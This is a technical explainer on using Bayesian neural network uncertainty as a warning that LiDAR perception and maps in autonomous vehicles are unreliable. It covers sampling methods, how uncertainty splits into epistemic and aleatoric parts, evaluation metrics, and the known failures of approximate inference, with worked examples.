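# Bayesian neural network uncertainty as a warning of unreliable perception and maps in autonomous vehicles

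## How a Bayesian neural network reports its uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single fixed value for each. Each set of weights drawn from the distribution produces its own prediction, so the network gives a spread of predictions for one input, whereas an ordinary network gives only one. Researchers in autonomous driving have proposed treating a wide spread as a warning that the vehicle should not rely on the object it has detected or the map it carries. How useful the warning is depends on whether the spread provides more information than a count of the available data, which takes almost no computation, and on whether a vehicle that acts on the warning drives more safely.

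Much of the work concerns LiDAR (light detection and ranging). A LiDAR unit fires laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the surface is 30 metres away. That distance and the direction of the beam give a point in space, called a return. Each return is evidence of a surface at that point and of empty space between it and the sensor. The beams spread out, so they provide less evidence about distant surfaces. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart strike a facing wall 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Glass, black paint and wet asphalt may produce no return.

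Perception estimates which objects and surfaces surround the vehicle now, for example by drawing a box around each car or labeling each LiDAR point. It has to finish before the next scan arrives, typically a tenth of a second later. Mapping combines many scans into a lasting record of a place, usually a grid in which each cell (a voxel, in three dimensions) stores the probability that something solid occupies it, or a probability for each class of surface. A map error stays until somebody surveys the place again, whereas the next scan may correct a perception error. But engineers can compute a map overnight, with methods far too slow for a moving car.

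### Why a confidence score is a poor warning

Ordinary classifiers already put out a number that looks like a measure of doubt. The last layer computes a raw score $f_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Engineers usually call a classifier's largest softmax output its confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread it as a measure of how far to trust the model. In their sketch, the fitted score keeps rising or falling beyond the last training example, and softmax pushes it towards 0 or 1. A point far from all the data is therefore assigned to class 1 with probability 1. With two classes, a score difference of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993. If the input moves further from the data and the difference grows to 10, the confidence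 rises to 0.99995, even though the training data now have less bearing on the answer.

Softmax confidence drops mainly where two training classes meet. *Last Layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem of two interlocking crescents, in which the softmax network is uncertain along the dividing line and certain nearly everywhere else, including regions with no data. A detector with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian must assign those three classes probabilities that sum to one, even when the laser points come from a mattress lying in the lane.

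### From prior to prediction

The Bayesian remedy starts from a prior, $p(w)$: a probability distribution over the weights $w$, chosen before any data come in. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Training data $D$ then turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution over weights given those data, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

Here $p(D\mid w)$, the likelihood, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Ordinary training keeps a single point of the posterior. As Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, note, looking for the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior is the same thing as training with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps the whole distribution and averages over it. The result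 is the posterior predictive distribution for a new input $x$:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m).$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners estimate it with the average on the right, taken over $M$ sets of weights drawn from the posterior or an approximation of it.

The average is informative because the sampled networks can disagree on inputs unlike the training data. They agree on the training examples because any weights with high posterior probability fit those examples. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön illustrate this in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* with a noisy sine curve and 1,000 training points between −3 and 3. A single network trained to output a mean and a variance matches the curve and its noise inside that interval,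 but its predictions are just as confident outside it. When the same kind of network averages over 1,000 sampled weight sets, the predicted uncertainty increases outside the interval.

### Splitting the spread in two

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more suitable data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation itself, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. For example, more training will not settle what a blurred shape at 80 metres is, but driving closer will, because that changes the observation. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, show both kinds in road scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty is concentrated at the outlines of objects and on distant objects. Epistemic uncertainty is high on pixels that are hard for the model, including,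 in one failure, a footpath the network did not recognise.

For a regression task, where the output is a number such as a distance, the split follows from the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

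The first term needs a network that predicts its own noise. Kendall and Gal give the network two outputs, an estimate $\hat y$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and train it to minimise

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2 .$$

A large predicted variance shrinks the first term, which limits the damage from a noisy target, and raises the second, which keeps training from settling on a large variance everywhere. The network therefore learns to predict the noise without anyone labelling it. Suppose four sampled networks put a wall at 19.8, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.2 metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.01 square metres. The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, 0.01, and the epistemic part is the variance of the four estimates, 0.02. The total variance is 0.03 square metres, which is a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres.

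Classification uses entropy in place of variance. The entropy of a set of class probabilities, $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5 each. With $p_m$ for the prediction of the $m$-th sampled network, the decomposition reads

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy: aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x)}_{\text{mutual information: epistemic}} .$$

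In practice, one computes the mutual information as the difference between the first two quantities. It is the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between the sampled networks. It is also the information about the weights that one would gain by observing the true outcome, as *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (2022) explains. If there is only one set of weights, every $p_m$ is the same and the mutual information is zero. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) therefore records an epistemic uncertainty of zero for its single-network baseline on every input. This zero follows from the formula and does not measure how familiar the input was.

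Variance and mutual information do not always agree. For example, one sampled network might put a surface at 10 or 14 metres with equal odds, while another puts it around 12 metres with a standard deviation of 2. Both predictions have mean 12 and variance 4, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the predictions differ. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information detects this kind of disagreement because it depends on the full shape of each prediction. But Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) recounts.

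Three example map cells show why the split is useful. In cell A, every sampled network gives an occupancy probability of 0.5. In cell B, half the networks give 0.98 and the other half give 0.02. Both cells average 0.5, so they would look identical in a map that stored only the average. In cell C, included for comparison, all the networks give 0.98.

| Cell | Occupancy probabilities from the sampled networks | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
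|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 from all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 from half, 0.02 from half | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.98 from all | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Variance splits the same way. The total is 0.25 in both cells, but in A all of it is aleatoric, while in B about 0.02 is aleatoric and 0.23 epistemic. Cell A could lie in a thin hedge, where some pulses stop and others pass through. Every network has learned that the two outcomes are equally likely there, and further scans of the same kind would confirm this. Cell B could lie behind a parked van. The training data support two confident but incompatible predictions about it, and a clear view from the other side would rule one out. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists the decisions that need only the epistemic part, which is reducible: which data to collect next, which predictions to withhold, and which inputs to treat as out-of-distribution,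 meaning unlike the training data.

If cell C is actually empty, all the networks are wrong, and neither part of the uncertainty decomposition indicates the error.

### Drawing the sets of weights

Methods for obtaining the sampled weights differ in how closely they follow the posterior and how much computation they need. Five are common, and they are called sampling-based methods because each compares the predictions of many sets of weights.

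Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing system. Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. It is normally switched off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the network $T$ times on each input, with a new random pattern of dropped units each time, to get $T$ predictions. They proved that training with dropout before every weight layer amounts to fitting a simple distribution to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (a probability model over functions). In this simple distribution, each column of a weight matrix holds either its learned values or zeros. The spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses.

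The method needs no extra weights and no retraining if the network already used dropout, but it slows prediction. Kendall and Gal drew 50 samples per image, which often made prediction fifty times slower where the whole network had to run for each sample. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process one image of 640 by 480 pixels, so fifty runs in sequence would take 7.5 seconds. Current hardware is faster, but fifty runs in sequence still take fifty times as long as one. Running the samples in parallel helps if memory allows it, and a network with dropout only in its last few layers has to repeat only those layers.

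Variational inference replaces sampling from the posterior with fitting. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and adjusts $q$ until it lies as close as possible to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide. In the mean-field version each weight has a Gaussian of its own, independent of all the others. Blundell and colleagues train such networks with a procedure they call Bayes by Backprop, which minimises

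$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big].$$

The first term keeps $q$ near the prior, and the second rewards a good fit to the data. Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise $z$, one number per weight, and forms the weights $w=\mu+\sigma z$ from the current means and standard deviations. It then evaluates the objective at those weights, computes the gradient with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and adjusts both slightly to lower the objective. After training, $q$ can supply any number of weight sets. The method doubles the number of parameters, because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and each sample again needs a run of the network. It also approximates the posterior with a single Gaussian peak and no correlation between weights, whereas the posterior of a large network has many separate peaks.

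Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics looks almost the same as ordinary training. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, take the usual update from a small batch of $n$ examples out of $N$ and add noise:

$$\Delta w_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(x_i\mid w_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_t).$$

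The step size $\epsilon_t$ shrinks over time, which turns the optimiser into a sampler. At each step, the random choice of batch contributes a variance proportional to $\epsilon_t^2$, and the added noise contributes a variance of $\epsilon_t$. While the steps are large, the batch noise dominates and the weights move towards good values as in normal training. Once the steps are small, the added noise dominates and the weights move around the posterior instead of converging to its maximum. One then saves a copy of the weights at intervals as a posterior sample. An exact version would test every step and reject some, but the rejection rate falls to zero with the step size, so Welling and Teh omit the test.

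Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, but small steps explore slowly. Welling and Teh estimate that crossing the posterior once takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, a full pass through the data. Runs are long in practice. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) includes a comparison that used 10,000 passes through a small image dataset to collect 900 weight sets. Gustafsson and colleagues add that with limited computation the method can have difficulty reaching the different peaks of the posterior.

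Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is designed to sample from the posterior itself. It treats the negative logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape, so that probable weights lie in the valleys. It gives the current weights a random push, simulates their motion over the landscape in many small steps, as if they were a particle, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. Each step requires the gradient over the entire training set. Given unlimited time, the accepted weights are true samples from the posterior, so researchers use this method to judge the others.

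Sampling this way takes a long time. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on 512 specialised processors for a network of modest size and 40,960 small photographs. A single sample took 70,248 steps, and the full run of 720 retained samples took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They present the method as a scientific instrument and say they are not proposing it for practical use. For some test images, the probability of the correct label was near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others, the same pattern as in cell B. Vellenga and colleagues, several of them at Volvo, reduced the computation by training a network normally, freezing everything except the last layer and sampling that layer alone. Their approximation covers only uncertainty about how to weigh the learned features. If the frozen layers have merged two different kinds of object into one, sampling the last layer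 cannot separate them.

To build a deep ensemble, one trains the same architecture several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. This procedure doesn't involve a posterior, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced it as an alternative to Bayesian inference. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that it is still approximate Bayesian inference, because separate training runs tend to land on separate peaks of the posterior, and a few well-placed points can represent a distribution with many peaks better than many points clustered around one. An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ training runs, $M$ stored copies and $M$ runs for each prediction.

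Vellenga and colleagues note that total computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, even when they run in parallel. A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. To meet such limits, researchers have developed single-pass methods, which estimate uncertainty from one run of the network. In evidential learning, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. In the form that *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes, the epistemic uncertainty equals the aleatoric uncertainty divided by a "virtual observation count" that the network itself estimates. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty instead fits Gaussian distributions to the internal features that a trained network computes for its training examples. It treats a new input as uncertain if its features fall where those distributions have low density. Neither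 method compares different sets of weights, so their epistemic uncertainty is calculated differently from the 0.86 bits of cell B.

### From cell values to an uncertainty map

An uncertainty map stores, for each cell or point, the uncertainty of the prediction made there. There are two ways to fill one. In the first, the network takes a map coordinate as input and returns the probability that it is occupied. One runs all the sampled networks at each cell centre and stores the mean probability, the expected entropy and the mutual information. Cells A and B then look alike on a map of predictive entropy, but on a map of mutual information A is dark and B is bright.

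In the second, the network labels the sensor data and a separate step carries the labels into the map. Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping*, do this indoors with a depth camera, though their formulation also covers LiDAR scans. Each voxel, 10 centimetres on a side, starts with equal probability for every class. The network processes an image 32 times with dropout on, which gives every pixel a mean prediction and a measure of how much the 32 predictions vary. The known camera position and the depth reading determine which voxel each pixel belongs to, and that voxel's class probabilities change accordingly. One voxel receives many pixels from many images, and merging their uncertainties by taking the mean, the maximum or the latest value produces different maps from the same network outputs.

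Colour scales can also mislead. Vellenga and colleagues state that they normalise the colours in each of their plots, which is common practice. The brightest region in such a plot is the most uncertain one shown, but its uncertainty may still be quite low in absolute terms. A warning needs a fixed threshold in bits or square metres, and the engineer has to choose it using data other than the map in question.

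### Two baselines with one name

The obvious alternative to an uncertainty map is a map of where data are sparse. But "data density" refers to two quantities, which can give opposite results.

Return count is the number of LiDAR measurements that fall in a map cell or on an object. It depends on distance, what blocks the view and how long the vehicle stayed. Storing it takes one integer per cell, and computing it requires no neural network. Training-data density is how much training data lies near an input in the feature space that the network or the analyst uses. Computing it requires a measure of nearness and either the training set or a summary of it, such as a fitted Gaussian. Either quantity can be low when the other is high. An ordinary saloon car at 80 metres may return only six points even though the training set contains thousands of similar cars, while a person on a recumbent tricycle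 at 5 metres may return a thousand points but resemble nothing in the training set.

In one case, a return count is close to a training-data density. When a network takes coordinates as its input and learns a single place from scans of that place, the returns in and around a cell are the training data near that input. The network's uncertainty is then worth computing only if it adds information that the count lacks. It may, because some places need more data than others. Depeweg and colleagues built a toy problem in which epistemic uncertainty peaks away from the corner where data are scarcest.

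### How to score a warning

Three kinds of measurement recur in the evidence. Calibration is the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies: of all the cells that a network calls occupied with probability 0.9, about 90% should turn out to be occupied. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

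$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big| .$$

If 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 800 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in their bin is 0.1. For regression, Kendall and Gal compare the share of errors within a given range with the share that the predicted distribution implies. A well-calibrated model can still fail to warn of unreliable predictions. In a town where 30% of cells are occupied, a model that outputs 0.3 for every cell has zero calibration error but does not show which cells to distrust. Calibration error is undefined for mutual information, which is not the probability of any event.

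Error detection tests whether a network is more uncertain about its wrong predictions than its correct ones. Researchers usually score it with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged by mistake as the uncertainty threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct ones have uncertainties of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Researchers also use the AUROC to score the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, with those inputs in place of errors. The two scores measure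 different things, because a network can label an unfamiliar object correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

The AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells are wrong, and a threshold catches 90 of them while flagging a tenth of the correct cells. Most of the flagged cells, 990 of 1,080, would then be correct.

A risk-coverage curve relates more closely to the decision a vehicle has to make. It plots the error rate among the predictions kept (the risk) against the fraction kept (the coverage) as the most uncertain predictions are discarded first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, a risk of 5% at full coverage. If the 100 most uncertain predictions include 40 of the errors, discarding them leaves 10 errors in 900, a risk of about 1.1%. Discarding 100 at random would leave the risk at 5% on average. Kendall and Gal plot a similar curve, in which precision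 rises as they remove the most uncertain pixels. Gustafsson and colleagues report a related single number, the area under the sparsification error curve, which measures how far the ranking falls short of an ideal one that removes the largest errors first.

The curve does not show what happens to the discarded predictions. In Gal and Ghahramani's example, a post office passes the envelopes its model is unsure of to a human sorter. A car has no human sorter, and at 100 kilometres an hour it travels 2.8 metres between LiDAR scans, so the more coverage it gives up, the more often it has to brake, change course or rely on another sensor.

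## What theory says about uncertainty and the amount of data

In the simplest Bayesian map, the epistemic variance of a cell depends on its return count and on nothing else in the data. Suppose the map stores the height of the road surface in decimetres, and each cell has a weight of its own that no other cell shares. Before any data come in, the weight has a Gaussian distribution with precision $a$, where precision means one divided by the variance. Each return measures the height with Gaussian noise of precision $b$. The precisions of independent Gaussian measurements add up, so after $n$ returns the epistemic variance is

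$$\frac{1}{a+nb}.$$

Take $a=1$ and $b=4$, which means a prior standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a measurement error of 5.

| Returns in the cell | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.25 | 0.309 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

The formula does not use the measured heights, so an engineer could compute the whole uncertainty map from the counts alone. Because more returns always mean a lower variance, ranking the cells by variance gives the same order as ranking them by count, and the two warnings have identical AUROC scores and risk-coverage curves. The Bayesian calculation adds only a physical unit. A variance of 0.059 square decimetres corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 centimetres, which a planner can compare with the vehicle's ground clearance.

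The same equivalence appears in reinforcement learning, where some programs receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) uses a bonus of nearly the same form as this variance and notes that, when each state has its own feature, the bonus reduces to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that state.

Uncertainty about occupancy depends on the outcomes of the measurements as well as their number. Suppose a cell stops an unknown fraction of the pulses that reach it, and every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the following values, in bits.

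| Pulses stopped / passed | Mean occupancy | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.279 |
| 20 / 0 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.028 |
| 20 / 1 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.029 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Mutual information still depends mainly on the number of pulses. It is almost the same for a cell that stopped all of 100 pulses as for one that stopped 50 of 100, although their predictive entropies are far apart. The one qualitative difference from a count is that mutual information can show more uncertainty after more data. It rises slightly when a pulse passes through a cell that had stopped the previous 20.

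Such rises are exceptions. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that a new measurement never increases mutual information on average over the measurement's possible values, provided that the measurements are independent once the weights are known. Their proof also shows that the expected drop at a location equals the information that the new measurement carries about the outcome there. If every cell has its own weight, a return in one cell carries no information about the next.

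### When cells share features

Real maps contain regularities. A road surface continues behind a parked car, and a wall usually has a straight face. A model can use them if its cells share weights. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of features of location $x$, let the prediction be $\phi(x)^\top w$, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix with the features of one measurement in each row. The epistemic variance becomes

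$$\phi(x)^\top\big(aI+b\,\Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses the standard posterior for Bayesian linear regression as a sanity check for neural methods. In that posterior, the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ depends on both the amount of data and the directions in feature space that the data cover.

Suppose a strip of road has height $w_0+w_1x$, so that $\phi(x)=(1,x)$. The vehicle collects 50 returns from the cell at $x=-1$, 50 from the cell at $x=1$, and none from the cell at $x=0$, which is hidden by a parked car. With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, the variance is $(1+x^2)/401$, which is 0.0050 in each measured cell and 0.0025 in the hidden one. The hidden cell therefore has the lowest variance of the three, equal to that of a cell with 100 returns in the map without sharing.

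The reverse case, high uncertainty despite many measurements, is harder to construct. In this model, $n$ measurements with exactly the same features keep the variance at those features below $1/(nb)$, so an input that the sensor has measured many times cannot have high variance. But a cell covers many inputs. Suppose one laser ring crosses a wide cell and puts 100 returns on its centre line. These returns determine the height along the line but give no information about the slope across it. With features $(1,u)$, where $u$ is the offset from the line, the variance at the edge $u=1$ is about 1.00. Four returns in another cell, two on each edge, give a variance of 0.12 at the same place, so the cell with 25 times as many returns has more than eight times the variance there.

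Osband and colleagues similarly distinguish posterior uncertainty from training-data density. They compare the posterior uncertainty of a linear model's prediction with a novelty score from a Gaussian density fitted to the observed inputs. The two do not match, even though the model is simple and the density estimate suits the data.

A Bayesian model can therefore add to a return count an assumption about which measurements bear on which cells, but that assumption may be false. If there is a pothole 10 centimetres deep under the parked car, the straight-road model still predicts the height there with an epistemic standard deviation of half a centimetre, so it is wrong by 20 standard deviations. Another 100 returns from the two neighbouring cells would halve the variance but leave the error unchanged. A return count would have flagged the cell because it had no returns. Izmailov, Nicholson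 and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, credit Domingos, Minka, Masegosa and others with exploring this failure, in which the posterior narrows although no setting of the weights describes the world well.

A regression network with frozen features and a Bayesian last layer follows the formula exactly, with $\phi(x)$ computed by the earlier layers. A full Bayesian neural network also has uncertain features, and approximate sampling adds errors unrelated to the data.

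### Gaps between scanned areas

A map builder would expect uncertainty to rise in an unscanned gap between two scanned stretches, unless the model has a good reason to interpolate. Two of the most common approximations may be unable to produce that rise. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) raised the problem for mean-field variational inference. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) then proved two limits for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

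For Monte Carlo dropout without dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two points on a straight line it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. For mean-field Gaussians, the variance between two points cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those points, but this holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin. In both cases, if the variance is low at the two end points, it must also be low between them.

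The proof for dropout starts from the network's output, which is a sum of unit activations, each multiplied by an output weight. The approximation makes these weights independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the separate variances. Each of these grows with the square of an activation, and that square is a convex function of the input. Correlated weights could add negative terms that let the variance rise in the gap and fall again at the data. Neither approximation allows such correlations, so a better optimiser or a different prior does not help.

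Exact inference does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of data in a plane and compared the approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with a Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process were much less certain between the clusters than at them, while the two approximations were as confident in the gap as at the data. They name spatio-temporal data as a case where this matters, and a network that takes map coordinates as input uses such data.

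Researchers disagree about whether depth removes the problem. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. In their experiments, though, training did not find those solutions. Deeper networks often underestimated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of about ten. When training started from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, it removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is partly the cause.

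Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued in 2020 that the mean-field approximation becomes less restrictive with depth. Foong and colleagues reply that this argument rests on image-classification scores and comparisons of weights, whereas their own work compares predictions. In response, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) presents a three-layer mean-field network, with 100 units per layer, that shows considerable uncertainty in a gap in the data, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. Both sides agree that shallow mean-field networks fail and that sampling does better. They disagree about how much of the uncertainty a trained deep network recovers, and the amount may depend on the task.

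The practical harm can be large. Foong and colleagues used each model to select 50 points to label from a dataset of 11,934 ship engine measurements, always taking the point with the highest variance. They scaled the data so that always predicting zero gives an error near 1.

| Model with one hidden layer | Error, points chosen by variance | Error, points chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
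| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The mean-field network never sampled several of the clusters that lay between others. With four hidden layers, the two approximations did about as well as random choice. An operator who used such a variance to choose which streets to resurvey might do no better than by choosing at random.

The 2019 paper also points out that the usual benchmark splits do not test for this fault. A random split of map points would not test for it either, because nearly every test point would have training points on all sides. Holding out whole blocks of the map would expose the fault. In the same paper, the linearised Laplace approximation, a decades-old method that fits one correlated Gaussian around the trained weights, did far better in gaps in the data.

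### Repeated returns and larger networks

The variance $1/(a+nb)$ falls with every return, even one that repeats an earlier return. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed dropout rate does not fall in this way. The training objective is an average over the data, so copying the dataset a hundred times leaves the average, the best weights and the spread of the predictions unchanged. A stationary vehicle that repeatedly scans the same wall collects near-copies of the same data.

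In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already argued that the dropout rate must fall as data accumulate, and they proposed learning it. Their objective includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, divided by the number of data points so that it matters less as the dataset grows. They tested the method on a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, using between 10 and 10,000 points. As the number of points increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell, the estimated noise approached 1, and the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but object that it doesn't guarantee how fast the uncertainty shrinks or how far it is from the exact answer.

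The uncertainty from fixed-rate dropout does change when the new data are not copies of existing data. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on growing subsets of standard datasets. With dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5, the average epistemic uncertainty fell roughly as a power of the dataset size. They found similar laws for deep ensembles and Markov chain sampling. The exponent depended on the method and the training settings. In one configuration, which combined dropout with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty increased with more data. The simple formula's $1/N$ rate holds for models whose parameters can each be identified from the data, which is not true of large networks.

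Fellaji and colleagues tested deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning, and consistently found that larger networks had lower mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should rise with model size, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit the same data. More data usually lowered mutual information, with some clear exceptions. A related paper, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024), reports that the measure collapses in large models and sometimes when training data are scarce, which is when a warning would be most useful. It also shows that this collapse affects the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

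Fellaji and colleagues attribute the problem to poor approximation of the posterior rather than to mutual information itself. In their experiments, adding a loss term that makes ensemble members disagree in the absence of data restored both expected trends. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty rose with the size of a convolutional network under one variational method, stayed flat under dropout, and fell with size in vision transformers. Unlike a return count, uncertainty can therefore change with network size, so a threshold in bits chosen for one network does not carry over to a larger one, even if the training data and the map are the same.

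### Outside the training data

Where no data bear on a prediction, the variance formula gives the prior variance, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x)/a$, where $a$ is the prior precision. With a single feature equal to 1, a precision of 1 gives a variance of 1 and a precision of 0.01 gives a variance of 100. The right value cannot be determined from measurements made elsewhere. It is also hard to judge from a prior on the weights whether the outputs will have a sensible spread. Foong and colleagues calculate that in a network of four hidden layers with 50 units each, the common choice of a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000, far too large for data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

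Deep ensembles have no explicit prior over functions, and their members can agree even where no data supports their predictions. If every training target is zero, all members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues counter this by adding a fixed random network to each member and training only the original network. The members still agree on the training data, but the random networks make their predictions differ elsewhere. For linear Gaussian models, they prove that this procedure samples from the exact posterior if suitable noise is added to the training targets.

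Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that accurate sampling can make predictions less accurate under covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. On unaltered photographs, a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. On heavily pixelated photographs, it was 44% accurate, against 69% for the ordinary network. For handwritten digits under artificial fog or changed brightness, the accuracy of one version of the sampled network fell to the level of guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

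The cause is input directions that the training data do not cover. Images of handwritten digits always have black corners, so the weights attached to corner pixels always multiply zero. The data therefore contain no evidence about those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes them to zero, but sampling draws them at random from the prior, so when noise lights up a corner, each sampled network multiplies it by a different random number. The paper proves that the same thing happens for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training data. A LiDAR network might have this problem if a roof rack blocked certain beams on every training vehicle and the fleet later added a vehicle without one.

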